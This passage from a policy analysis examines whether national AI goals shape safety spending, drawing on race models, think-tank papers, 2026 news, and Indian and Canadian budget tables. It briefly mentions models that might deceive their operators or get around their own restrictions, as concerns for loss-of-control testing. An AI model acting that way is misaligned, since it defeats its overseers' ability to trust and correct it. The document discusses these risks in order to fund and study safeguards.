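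Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than players facing 60%, and people's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis, the researchers found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, and if they were behind rather than ahead. The effect of the opponent's choice is fairly solid. The effect of position is less certain than the paper's title suggests, since it was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (*p* = 0.048) but not in another (*p* = 0.113).

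Every pair in the experiment raced under the same competitive rules, with no non-racing group for comparison, so the results can't show that racing made people less careful. They suggest that a rival's visible shortcuts may matter more than the size of the danger, at least among volunteers playing for small stakes.

Other models address whether states have to race at all. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) analyses two states that can each race or pause, and reports an argument that they face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so rewording a mission would achieve nothing. In a trust dilemma, each state would rather hold back if the other does too, and races only for fear that the other will. A government's declared goal could then matter a great deal, because its rival would use it to judge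 whether that government intends to race.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that choose how fast to develop AI under a shared risk of disaster. When the risk is low, they race. At intermediate levels, racing and joint restraint are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety research favours restraint, but even very fast progress doesn't rule out a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, the players race however large the catastrophe would be. As evidence that companies sacrifice safety for speed, the paper cites safety researchers who resigned from OpenAI and other laboratories in 2024. They complained about commercial deadlines, though, so their resignations are weak evidence about national missions.

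The models also differ on the effects of secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge of capabilities raises the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain, according to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). This matters for public testing because governments rely on their testers partly to estimate how far ahead or behind the rival is.

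### The harm done by talk of a race

Talk of a race might do damage even if no race exists. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and governance and a higher risk of conflict. It also looks for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration instead. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019), a defence think tank, similarly warned that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems.

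Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, explain how belief in an AI race could be self-fulfilling. One country invests heavily because it thinks it is in a race. Its rival sees the investment as a threat and does the same, and each round of spending seems to confirm that the race was real all along. Arbel and Tokson add that talk of a race gives companies an excuse to neglect safety.

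Arbel and Tokson also argue that there isn't much of a prize, because AI has no finish line and a leader loses its advantage as competitors copy it. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. If they are right, Armstrong's model badly exaggerates the winner-takes-all prize, and states that race are acting on a mistaken belief. Their argument is weakest for AI that improves itself, which might turn a short lead into a lasting one. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the returns would grow fast enough, but a government that disagreed would have a rational motive to hurry.

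There is good evidence that talk of an AI race reaches people with power. When US defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered AI into military systems, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means making AI systems act as people intend. Senator Ted Cruz has used the race with China to argue against European-style regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) includes this among several examples and accuses officials and companies of using national security to avoid rules.

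Most of this evidence is about regulation, however, and a government can drop rules for companies while spending more on its own tests. The claim that goals of national power crowd out safety budgets needs further evidence that testers lose money or staff when rhetoric about an AI race gets stronger.

Governments also may not have started the rush. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the US-China race is largely "a fiction", promoted almost entirely in the West, and that the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes those companies promoting the story of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. If this account is right, the national mission comes partly from the companies' race, and changing the mission might not slow the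 companies much.

### Why a security goal can pay for testing

Advocates of the security view can accept all of this and still argue that fear of attack persuades treasuries to fund tests they would not fund for safety alone.

Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) make the fullest version of this argument in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, also published by CNAS. They argue that the government needs its own experts because knowledge of advanced AI is concentrated in a handful of companies that know little about national security and have no commercial reason to manage risks to the whole country. They call risk management a prerequisite for progress. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl held back nuclear power for decades, and they argue that an AI disaster could do the same to American AI.

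Somebody who cares only about beating China could accept that argument. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's agenda, comes close to this position. Its paper *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, asks Congress for $50-100 million a year for the US testing center. The center would check models for biological, chemical and cyber dangers, help American companies win the race, and report quarterly on the state of the competition.

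The Institute for Progress argues that the center could carry out everything the AI Action Plan asks of it for roughly the price of one F-35 fighter jet. Officials could then learn whether freely downloadable models help people make biological weapons and whether foreign models contain hidden backdoors, questions that most defence committees would take seriously.

Events in 2026 gave this view some support. In April the AI company Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that more powerful models had alarmed federal officials, and that the White House reversed course to back some safety measures. Trump at first withdrew the planned executive order because he worried that it "could have been a blocker" to the American lead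 over China, according to The Washington Times (2026). He signed a version on 2 June.

That order could support either view. Fear of cyberattacks got the government early access to new models. But Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) notes that the signed text encourages companies to give 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. Participation is voluntary. Worry about China may explain the shorter period, though the news reports don't establish this.

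A government that wants to lead in AI will sometimes halt its own country's models. Two of America's most capable models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June, and Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, attributes this to the US government, ruling out technical and business reasons. The shutdown is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which competition crowds out safety and nothing may delay the leading developers. It also suggests that the US was poorly prepared, since officials with better tests might have had milder options.

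Support for testing reaches well beyond people who usually worry about AI safety. Mike Rounds, the Republican chair of the Senate's subcommittee on military cybersecurity, joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in a letter about AI safety and cyber defence to the Director of National Intelligence and the White House science office, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* reports that the House committee on China also sees a role for the US center in preparing for risks from Chinese AI. The same article calls the center's funding precarious, so support from security-minded politicians had not yet given it a stable budget.

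### What security money may leave out

Critics of the security view reply that this money funds a narrow kind of safety. A defence ministry has little reason to ask whether a model rejects job applicants unfairly or hides its intentions from its developers.

The mission's effect on safety work is clearest in social harm. The AI Action Plan directs the center's parent agency to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. Salvador and colleagues want Congress to go further and bar the center from "DEI-related" (diversity, equity and inclusion) work. The mission also determines which biases the center still tests for, as the plan directs it to test Chinese models for bias towards the Chinese Communist Party.

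Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* complains more broadly that governments set up taskforces for hypothetical future systems while workers and people under algorithmic surveillance depend on outdated laws. This criticism applies to research on loss of control as much as to weapons tests, so critics of security funding don't all want the same thing in its place.

Loss of human control is a harder case. Egan and colleagues count it among the security risks, and Britain's new National Agentic Security Unit will deal with it directly. Some security tests are also relevant to it, because a model that can break into a computer network without help might also be able to get around its own restrictions. But such a test measures a model's abilities and gives little evidence of whether it would deceive its operators if it had the chance.

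Salvador and colleagues summarise 15 tasks that the American AI Action Plan gives the center. Only one explicitly covers research on understanding and controlling models, which the center would do with the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation. IFP estimated the cost of a cheaper and a fuller version of the center, and says the cheaper one couldn't afford to collaborate with DARPA, though it would still test for cyberattacks, weapons and Chinese propaganda. A think tank's estimate isn't a budget decision, but this one suggests that people who know the field would expect loss-of-control research to be cut first if money were short.

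The center's publications suggest the same. Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* lists evaluations of three Chinese models, including a joint assessment with Britain of Kimi K3's cyber abilities. The June order calls for tests of "advanced cyber capabilities", as quoted in JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

The order also classifies that testing process. Soon afterwards Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House about reports that the center had been told to stop publishing its findings, according to his office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had stopped publishing its research by November. Secrecy is sometimes sensible, since a detailed report on how a model attacks power stations would help attackers. But when results are secret, customers can't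 learn about dangers from them, and outside researchers can't check them for mistakes. A government could therefore spend more on testing and get less safety for each dollar.

Chatham House (2023), a British foreign-policy institute, warned that an aggressive race could turn ethical principles into a means of getting ahead. A government that funds testing because it helps the country win may cut the funding if testing turns out to slow the country down. Supporters of the security view could fairly answer that every budget depends on somebody's continued interest, and that fear of foreign attack has sustained that interest fairly reliably.

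### Where the two views part

Much of the dispute depends on whether safety and speed are substitutes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes two rival economies that each value their own AI capability minus some multiple of the other's. If alignment work slows the growth of capability, both cut that work to the minimum they can tolerate. If it doesn't, the conclusion no longer follows. This is the same question as the sign of *k* in the earlier example of an official with two tasks, applied to countries.

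Here too, the answer probably depends on the kind of safety work. Testing a finished model for three months before release delays it. Testing a rival's model takes only some of the country's specialists and computing power. Fixing a flaw that would let spies steal a model protects the country's lead, so a government focused on winning the race should want it done.

The views also differ over who bears the burden of safety. In the race models, a developer that takes precautions falls behind. A public testing center shifts part of the burden to taxpayers. Egan and colleagues cite expected AI investment of up to $320 billion by four American companies in 2025, and IFP's fuller version of the US center would cost about 0.03% of that, or $84 million a year. A government can easily afford both testing and a race, so lack of money would not justify neglecting testing.

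However, public money doesn't replace every precaution a company might cut. Officials can test a finished model, but only its developer can train it differently or delay its release. If a race led companies to spend less on such precautions while a worried government doubled its testing budget, public safety investment would rise, consistent with the security view. The models might still become more dangerous, consistent with the crowding-out view, but national budgets would show only the increase in public spending.

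The remaining disagreement is over which kind of safety counts, which is partly a question of values. People who worry far more about biological weapons than about unfair hiring software will consider a narrow testing program well focused. Those who most fear losing control of AI will want to know whether the testers look for deception as well as hacking skills, which they can't learn from a budget total.

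### What each view predicts

If goals of national power crowd out safety, safety's share of a national program's spending should fall when the government adopts a goal of beating a rival, and fall again when the rival catches up. Total safety spending could still rise if the whole program grew quickly. The effect should be clearer in deadlines than in budgets, with test periods getting shorter and compulsory checks becoming voluntary.

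The security view predicts that testing budgets will rise after a model shows an alarming ability, even if the stated mission is only dominance. The growth would be in tests for cyberattacks and weapons and in tests of foreign models, and defence or intelligence agencies would do more of the work. If the critics are right about narrowing, bias research would lose its funding early, and research on loss of control would survive mainly where officials can present it as a security problem. Governments would also publish less of what they find.

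A strong new Chinese model would be a useful test, because the two views predict different reactions in Washington. The crowding-out view predicts pressure to release American models sooner, with less testing. The security view predicts more money to examine the Chinese model and defend against it. Both could happen at once, so researchers would need to track the time allowed for testing as well as the money. If officials kept warning of AI-enabled attacks but left testing budgets flat for several years, the security view would look doubtful. The crowding-out view would look doubtful if rivalry intensified while safety kept its share of the program and testers had as much time as before.

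## The view that stated goals change little, and what comparisons of strategies show

The arguments about naming safety and about national rivalry both assume that a program's goal affects its budget. Sceptics doubt this and see a national AI strategy mainly as a message to investors, allies and voters. They think safety spending depends instead on scares, existing agencies, pressure from a determined official, or the previous year's budget. In their view, rewriting the mission would therefore have little effect on spending.

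### Incidents, agencies, champions and budgets

Recent events give sceptics some good evidence. In June 2026, two months after Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model, Germany's National Security Council decided to create an AI security institute. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, writes that the issue had gained wider attention during a public debate over the possible use of Mythos against the German financial system. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, date the formal decision to 8 June and describe the institute's scope as unsettled.

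Germany committed to an institute before agreeing on its mission. The digital industry association Bitkom wants it to study only the threats that the most advanced models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to cover privacy, employment and healthcare as well.

Japan's government drew up its AI Basic Plan in December 2025 and released a draft revision about six months later. The draft highlights the growing risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks and was written with models such as Mythos in mind, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. If new safety spending follows, a researcher could easily credit the new wording, even though the same alarm about cyberattacks led to both the wording and the spending.

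Britain pledged its institute an extra £120 million in October, also after a scare. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that concern had grown for months after OpenAI and Anthropic models were involved in security incidents during testing.

The order of events fits the sceptical view, but incidents can't fully explain how countries respond. After the same model alarmed both countries, Germany planned an institute, while Japan's draft emphasised cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers. The difference could have come from the two countries' stated goals or from the agencies they already had.

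Many governments build their testing bodies out of existing ones. Wählisch reports that France's institute joins four organisations with expertise in cybersecurity, digital research, technical testing and regulation, and that Germany's draws on its information security office and its network regulator. Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* contrasts Britain and the United States, which built new institutions, with the EU and Singapore, which repurposed old ones. A country with a strong cybersecurity office can start testing models fairly cheaply, and will probably test them for cyber dangers first, whatever its stated goal.

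Individuals can matter too. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, called an international AI safety summit in 2023. The Institute for Government, a think tank, suggested believing him when he said he cared about the subject, since the summit was unlikely to win many votes. UKTN (2024) reported the departure of Nitarshan Rajkumar, a civil servant who had spent two years creating the UK institute, the summit and a national computing resource. Sunak's representative for the summit said that few people deserved more credit than Rajkumar for the government's progress on AI. Farewell tributes tend to be generous, however, and an official goal may help an advocate win an argument.

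The evidence on budgets in general is mixed. In *Do Leaders Affect Government Spending Priorities?*, Brender and Drazen examined 71 democracies from 1972 to 2003 and found that replacing a national leader had no significant short-run effect on how central government divided its spending. If a new leader can't quickly shift spending between areas, new wording in a strategy seems unlikely to do so. But their data cover all central government spending, and a testing institute is so small that its budget could double or disappear without visibly affecting national totals.

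Hayo and Zahner (2025), in *Fiscal Talks*, found some evidence against the sceptical view. They matched the topics of German parliamentary debates from 1950 to 2020 with federal spending in nine areas, such as defence and education. Debate and spending moved together over the long term, and when they diverged, spending adjusted but debate did not. Political debate therefore seems to help predict later budgets. This doesn't show that a stated mission affects budgets, because parliaments also debate accidents and attacks, which could prompt first debate and then spending. Ivonchyk (2019), in *Gubernatorial Agendas and Fiscal Outcomes*, compared the speeches of US governors with state and city finances and concluded that a governor's agenda may be powerful in some policy areas but not all. Nobody has yet shown which group AI safety belongs to.

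### What 74 strategies have in common

If governments copy each other's strategies, the wording of any one strategy is a poor guide to that government's plans. The best evidence on copying is Faveri and Bhasin's comparison of 74 national strategies.

They read the strategies and built a codebook of the ideas in them, divided into goals (what the strategy is meant to achieve), approaches (how the government will pursue those goals) and principles (the values it promises to respect). They then reread each strategy and recorded only whether each code was present, so one sentence on an idea counts as much as a chapter with a budget.

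By this measure the strategies are very similar. Of the 74, 71 include support for national AI research and 68 include ethical AI use, making both more common than any of the goals. The strategies agree much less on matters that would constrain a government. Fewer than 30 focus on legislation and regulation or encourage public consultation.

Faveri and Bhasin suggest that later strategies adopted language from early ones, such as those of Canada, China and Finland, and that African governments with little capacity of their own used the African Union's strategy as a template. Both explanations are plausible, but a count of codes can't confirm them. Governments facing the same technology might independently decide that they want research, skills and public trust. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge that the causes of convergence need more study.

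The figure of 68 for ethical use reflects a principle in this codebook, which a government can satisfy by promising to respect privacy, without naming an agency to act on it. The narrower codes under it include transparency, trust, human dignity, inclusion, explainability, and safe and responsible AI. A government could take all of these seriously and still employ nobody to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, so the figure doesn't show that nearly every government supports AI safety. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", where governments adopt ethical language without commitments to match.

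Their codebook mentions safety in a few places, but always combined with something else, such as "Ensure Safety and Security". It has no code for a testing institute or a safety budget. They recommend that future studies add AI safety frameworks to the list.

The count of 23 strategies with human rights as a goal should also be interpreted carefully, because the codebook has a separate principle for upholding rights. The count would leave out a strategy that treats rights only as a limit on AI.

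The restriction to English also leaves a gap in the sample. Faveri and Bhasin report excluding 11 non-English strategies, although their country list labels 20 strategies with another language. Those 20 include strategies from six of the nine Latin American countries on the list, so the results may describe that region poorly.

The age of the documents matters more for safety. Of the 74 strategies, 51 date from 2022 or earlier, before Britain founded its testing institute in 2023. A strategy from 2019, the most common year in the sample, would be unlikely to include a budget for testing advanced models.

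### Why another study finds more national security

Faveri and Bhasin count national security as a goal in 15 of 74 strategies, or 20%. Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, report 45%. They give their sample size as 15–20 strategies, and their table lists 20, so 45% would be nine. The figures for research and ethics are much closer:

| Element | How Faveri and Bhasin code it | Faveri and Bhasin (74 strategies) | Nearest figure in Azin and Zandhessami (20 strategies) |
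|---|---|---|---|
| Support for AI research | Approach | 71 (96%) | 95%, research funding |
| Ethical AI use | Principle | 68 (92%) | 85%, ethical or responsible AI |
| Building capacity | Goal | 61 (82%) | No direct equivalent |
| Becoming an AI leader | Goal | 59 (80%) | 95%, economic competitiveness |
| Human rights | Goal | 23 (31%) | No direct equivalent |
| National security | Goal | 15 (20%) | 45% |

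The choice of countries could explain the whole gap. Azin and Zandhessami deliberately chose a varied sample, but a large share of it is large and rich countries, including the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea. If their nine strategies with a security goal were all among Faveri and Bhasin's 15, only six of the remaining 54 strategies, or 11%, would have such a goal. Both percentages could be right if security is a common goal among major powers but rare elsewhere.

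The studies also used different documents. Azin and Zandhessami read action plans and budget papers alongside each country's main strategy, using translations where necessary, which gave security more places to appear. They started with a list of objectives from earlier research, including national security, and added to it as they read, ending with 12. Coders who start with a category will probably find more examples of it. Faveri and Bhasin drew their categories from the texts, and put some material on safety and security under approaches instead of goals.

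Someone would have to code the same documents by both methods to find out how much each difference matters. Until then, neither 20% nor 45% is a good estimate of the share of governments that run their AI programs for security reasons.

### The same main goal, with more and less safety

A stated goal should matter less if governments that share it treat safety very differently. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) provide an example from Africa. They read the strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union, and rated how prominent development and safety were in each. They also read 35 speeches, press releases and public statements.

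Development rates "High" in the strategies of all 13 countries. Nigeria connects AI to its ambition of becoming a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be a hub for the continent. Safety rates low in six of the strategies (Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania), medium in South Africa's, medium-high in those of Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda, and high in those of Nigeria and Morocco.

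Sceptics can fairly point out that a development goal evidently doesn't determine how much attention safety gets. But the ratings can't show whether a stronger emphasis on development reduces that attention, because every country has the top mark for development. A finer scale might have distinguished a government that mentions growth on every page from one that only ranks it first among its goals.

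"Safety" here also covers ethics and governance generally. The risks the governments discuss are mostly disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan find little discussion of the risks of increasingly capable models or the concentration of power. They think one reason is that the familiar harms have identifiable victims and fit existing regulations. This explanation agrees with the sceptics' emphasis on existing institutions.

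A good safety rating doesn't necessarily lead to a safety institute. Iluobe and Selvan rate Kenya below Nigeria and Morocco, but note that it is the only African country in the international network of AI safety institutes. They acknowledge that strategies often contain aspirations beyond what a government can carry out, and their ratings measure public framing, not spending.

### One country, several documents

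Ethiopia's strategy rates medium-high for safety, but its leaders' statements rate low. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed has said that "our slumber worries me more than AI". A researcher could therefore describe Ethiopia as fairly attentive to safety or barely interested in it, depending on which source they used.

The same problem affects studies that use software to group countries by the content of their strategies. In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers scored the latest strategies of 56 countries on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They sorted countries with similar scores into four clusters. Germany was grouped with Saudi Arabia, and China with India and Japan.

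One comparison of national AI strategies placed the United States in a growth-oriented cluster based on its 2025 AI Action Plan. It notes that legislative recommendations from March 2026 would have put the country in a different cluster. Those recommendations are also official policy, but they are shorter and were written for a different purpose.

The eight themes also leave out national security and safety, so the clusters can't directly reflect the Action Plan's goal of global dominance. The United States is in the same cluster as Denmark and Sweden, which have no comparable ambition.

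An older comparison, *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2023), rated 34 strategies as high, medium or low on six aspects, including data management and AI governance. It rated the United States high on all six and Canada low on all six. Azin and Zandhessami, however, put Canada's strategy among their four most coherent, because it had few goals but connected them closely to ways of achieving them. Canada has since set up an AI safety institute, so its low governance rating was a poor guide to what it would do.

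Denford and colleagues also give sceptics evidence of a mismatch between stated goals and spending. No country's plan named defence as an industry it meant to support with AI, although the US Defense Department accounted for about 85% of federal AI spending in 2022. The American plan did include defence as a public service, which they counted separately, so the mismatch is smaller than the industry list alone suggests. But that list still gave no indication of where most of the money was going.

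One remedy is to read more than the main national strategy. A Stimson Center report used software to analyse 213 documents from 54 countries, including publications from ministries and commissions. Researchers at George Mason University found 38 countries with departmental or organisational plans that went beyond the national strategy. Wider reading also reduces the influence of early strategies, which discussed leadership more, as *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) notes of a study that clustered 12 of them. However, even a larger set of documents does not show what governments spent.

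### Order, targets and money

People who think missions matter can reasonably reply that Faveri and Bhasin's method can give identical scores to strategies with different priorities. Suppose two governments' strategies both mention leadership, research and ethical use. One puts leadership in the title, gives it a deadline and £2 billion, and mentions ethics in a closing paragraph. The other creates a testing body in its opening chapter and mentions leadership only in the foreword. The two strategies would score the same on those three codes, but the governments might spend their money very differently.

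According to this reply, the real mission lies in the order of the goals, the targets that officials must meet and the budget lines that pay for them. Azin and Zandhessami tried to measure something similar by scoring the connection between each goal and each policy tool from 0, where one of them was missing, to 3, where the documents explained how they worked together. Economic competitiveness was most strongly connected to research funding, and 85% of strategies made that connection explicit. Ethical AI was a common goal, but many strategies gave it little detail or money.

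This paper supports the reply. It identifies the connection between ethics and regulation as one of the strongest, present in 68% of strategies, and ethical AI as the goal that most often lacks suitable tools. The general pattern is believable, but the exact percentages aren't very reliable, because shares such as 68% and 78% are impossible with exactly 20 strategies.

Sceptics can answer that this reply risks becoming circular, because if a government's mission is defined as whatever it funds, the mission will always predict its spending. To avoid this, researchers have to identify the mission without looking at the safety budget. They could use the strategy's title, the order of its goals, and its non-safety targets, then check whether these predict government spending on testing.

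### Tests that would separate the views

Three comparisons would help to decide between the views, and they make different predictions for each:

| Test | Safety must be named | Rivalry crowds out safety | Security goals pay for safety | Stated goals change little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do programs with different goals spend differently on safety? | Yes, with a larger share where the mission names safety | Yes, with a smaller share where the goal is to beat a rival | Yes, with more for tests of cyber and weapons dangers | No, among countries with similar agencies and recent scares |
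| Does money move when a government rewrites a mission? | It rises when safety goes in and falls when safety comes out | Safety's share falls when beating a rival becomes the goal | It moves towards security work | No, unless an incident or a new budget round moves it |
| Do vague missions spend less on safety? | Unclear, since vagueness could protect safety or weaken all work | Not necessarily, since a precise goal of winning could be worse | Not if officials see a serious threat | No |

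Researchers comparing national programs need to choose which strategy documents to use, and how to group programs by stated mission, before they look at spending. Otherwise they can move the United States from one group to another until a pattern appears. They also need to compare the kind of safety work each program funds, in addition to its share of spending.

Comparing spending before and after a mission is rewritten is more informative than comparing countries, because the country and most of its agencies stay the same. But sceptics can nearly always attribute a rise in spending to an incident. In 2026, AI incidents were so frequent that almost any increase would have followed one within a few months. Cuts are better evidence. If a government removed safety from a mission and then cut the testing budget while models were becoming more dangerous, incidents could hardly be the reason. New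 ministers might have made the cut anyway, so a rewrite by ministers already in office is a better test. Researchers should also look at staff and management, in case officials have only relabelled existing work to fit the new mission.

Testing whether vague missions slow safety spending would require a measure of vagueness that doesn't depend on that spending, such as whether the goals have numbers and deadlines. Researchers would also have to compare safety spending with spending on the rest of each program, because vagueness might slow both. They have little to build on so far. *The politics of AI governance*, a research project at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, is still studying why some governments go further than others in turning broad strategies into specific arrangements for regulation and oversight.

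## Do programs with different goals spend differently on safety?

India is the easiest country to begin with because its government has published a budget for each part of its main AI program, including safety. Canada's figures are almost as clear. The American and Singaporean totals don't show how much goes to safety. The European Union makes companies pay for much of the safety work it wants, so that money would not appear in a program budget.

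Grouped by goal, the United States and China plausibly belong under national power; South Korea, Japan, Canada and the EU under competitiveness; and India and Singapore under welfare. The shares below count only work on AI systems themselves, as does the lower figure for Britain's October package.

### India's seven pillars

The Indian cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024. According to the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), an answer to a question in parliament, the aim is a "robust and inclusive AI ecosystem that aligns with the country's development goals". The same answer breaks down the mission's five-year budget, which totals roughly $1.2 billion at 2024 exchange rates.

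| Part of the mission | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre, which develops Indian models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Applications | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| **Total** | **10,371.92** | **100%** |

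India's AI mission budgets ₹20.46 crore for safety, which is about $2.4 million, or half a million dollars a year. It reserves five times as much for overheads and contingencies, and 223 times as much for computing.

This is a problem for the naming view. Safe and Trusted AI is one of the mission's seven pillars, and the announcement of the cabinet's decision on PMINDIA, the prime minister's website, listed tools for safe, trusted and ethical AI among its headline items. India therefore has what supporters of the view want, a named goal with money behind it. Naming safety may be why it received a small sum rather than nothing, but it clearly didn't secure a large one.

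By December 2024 the ministry had chosen eight projects. The Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur is studying machine unlearning, the removal of particular training data's influence from a finished model. Other teams work on reducing bias in datasets and in health care systems, protecting private data, explaining a model's decisions, checking fairness and auditing algorithms. The project closest to a testing institute's work is Track-LLM, a framework for assessing the transparency and risks of large language models. None of the eight titles mentions cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control. If the projects shared the whole budget line equally, each would get about $300,000.

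One would expect a program for inclusive development to focus on bias and privacy, so the goal may have influenced the kind of safety work. But the ministry chose among applicants, and most of the winners are universities, so the list may simply reflect what Indian academics were already studying.

It's also debatable whether welfare is India's main goal. The ministry's answer describes a vision of India as a global leader in AI. A later answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, mentions global leadership, "tech sovereignty", social good and global competitiveness within two sentences. An analyst could reasonably classify India under competitiveness instead, and the lowest share in the comparison would then belong to that group rather than to welfare.

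The published total was still ₹10,371 crore in July 2026, according to Ease My Prep's *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), an exam-preparation site's summary of a government release. But the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, reported 38,000 GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models), far more than the initial target of 10,000. By August 2026 officials had chosen to support 20 proposals for Indian foundation models and approved subsidised computing for 237 projects, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

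The main safety addition is an IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the government was still setting up in July 2026, according to ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). The institute's budget is unclear. If its only funding comes from the Safe and Trusted AI budget line, it will share half a million dollars a year with the research projects.

This is roughly what the multitask model would predict. GPUs are easy to count, and officials beat their GPU target almost fourfold, while the ministry's answer set no comparable target for safety. But safety was ahead of computing at the end of 2024, when the ministry had picked its eight safety projects and still had 19 bids to supply computing pending. Renting chips from existing suppliers is also quicker than building a new institute, so the institute's delay is weak evidence about priorities.

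All these shares are based on planned spending. The government allotted the mission ₹552 crore in its first budget year, later cut that estimate to ₹173 crore, and then allotted ₹2,000 crore in the next budget, according to Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget*. The whole mission evidently started slowly, and safety's share of the money actually spent could be higher or lower than 0.2%.

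### Canada's two payments of C$50 million

Canada allows a more controlled comparison. Its government announced two large AI packages, in 2024 and 2026, that both include money for the same safety institute but have rather different wording about safety.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Securing Canada’s Global AI Advantage* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, describes the 2024 package as measures to "secure Canada's global AI advantage". It lists five items:

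| Item in the 2024 package | C$ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure | 2,000 | 83.3% |
| Start-ups and adoption, through regional agencies | 200 | 8.3% |
| Help for smaller firms to build and use AI | 100 | 4.2% |
| Support for workers whom AI affects, over four years | 50 | 2.1% |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, over five years | 50 | 2.1% |
| **Total** | **2,400** | **100%** |

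Canada opened its AI safety institute in November 2024. In the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), officials called safe and responsible AI "a top priority". The institute funded research by outside experts, through the research organisation CIFAR, and projects at the National Research Council.

On 4 June 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a strategy called AI for All, which he summarized as "AI that builds Canada strong for all: that is our mission" (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). Safety is much more prominent in the full text, *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Government of Canada, 2026). Protecting Canadians is the first of its six pillars, and it calls trust the strategy's "north star".

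The strategy makes an economic argument for this. Only 12% of Canadian businesses used AI between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and an international survey ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems. The government concluded that low trust and low literacy were holding back adoption. The ministers wrote that "Trust is not a brake on innovation" and that a country that protects its people "can move faster". For a government document, this is an unusually plain claim that *k* is negative.

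If the government believed this and funded accordingly, safety's share should have risen. The institute got another C$50 million.

Safety's share of Canada's AI strategy funding depends on which total one uses. BetaKit's *Canada’s AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending* uses the official figure, which makes safety 2.2% of the package. A spokesperson described that figure as new and expanded funding, according to FIPA, a privacy association in British Columbia. iPhone in Canada's *Behind Ottawa’s New $2.9 Billion AI Bet* (2026) adds up the separate lines and gets C$2.86 billion of new money, which makes safety's share 1.7%. The difference between the two totals is close to the size of one of the strategy's C$500 million items, such as its growth fund for technology companies, so the official count may leave one of them out, though this is a guess.

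iPhone in Canada also gives a total of C$6.6 billion with earlier commitments included. Dividing C$50 million by that figure yields 0.8%, but the calculation is unfair, because it counts old money for computing and ignores the institute's own old money. With both payments to the institute included, the share is 1.5%.

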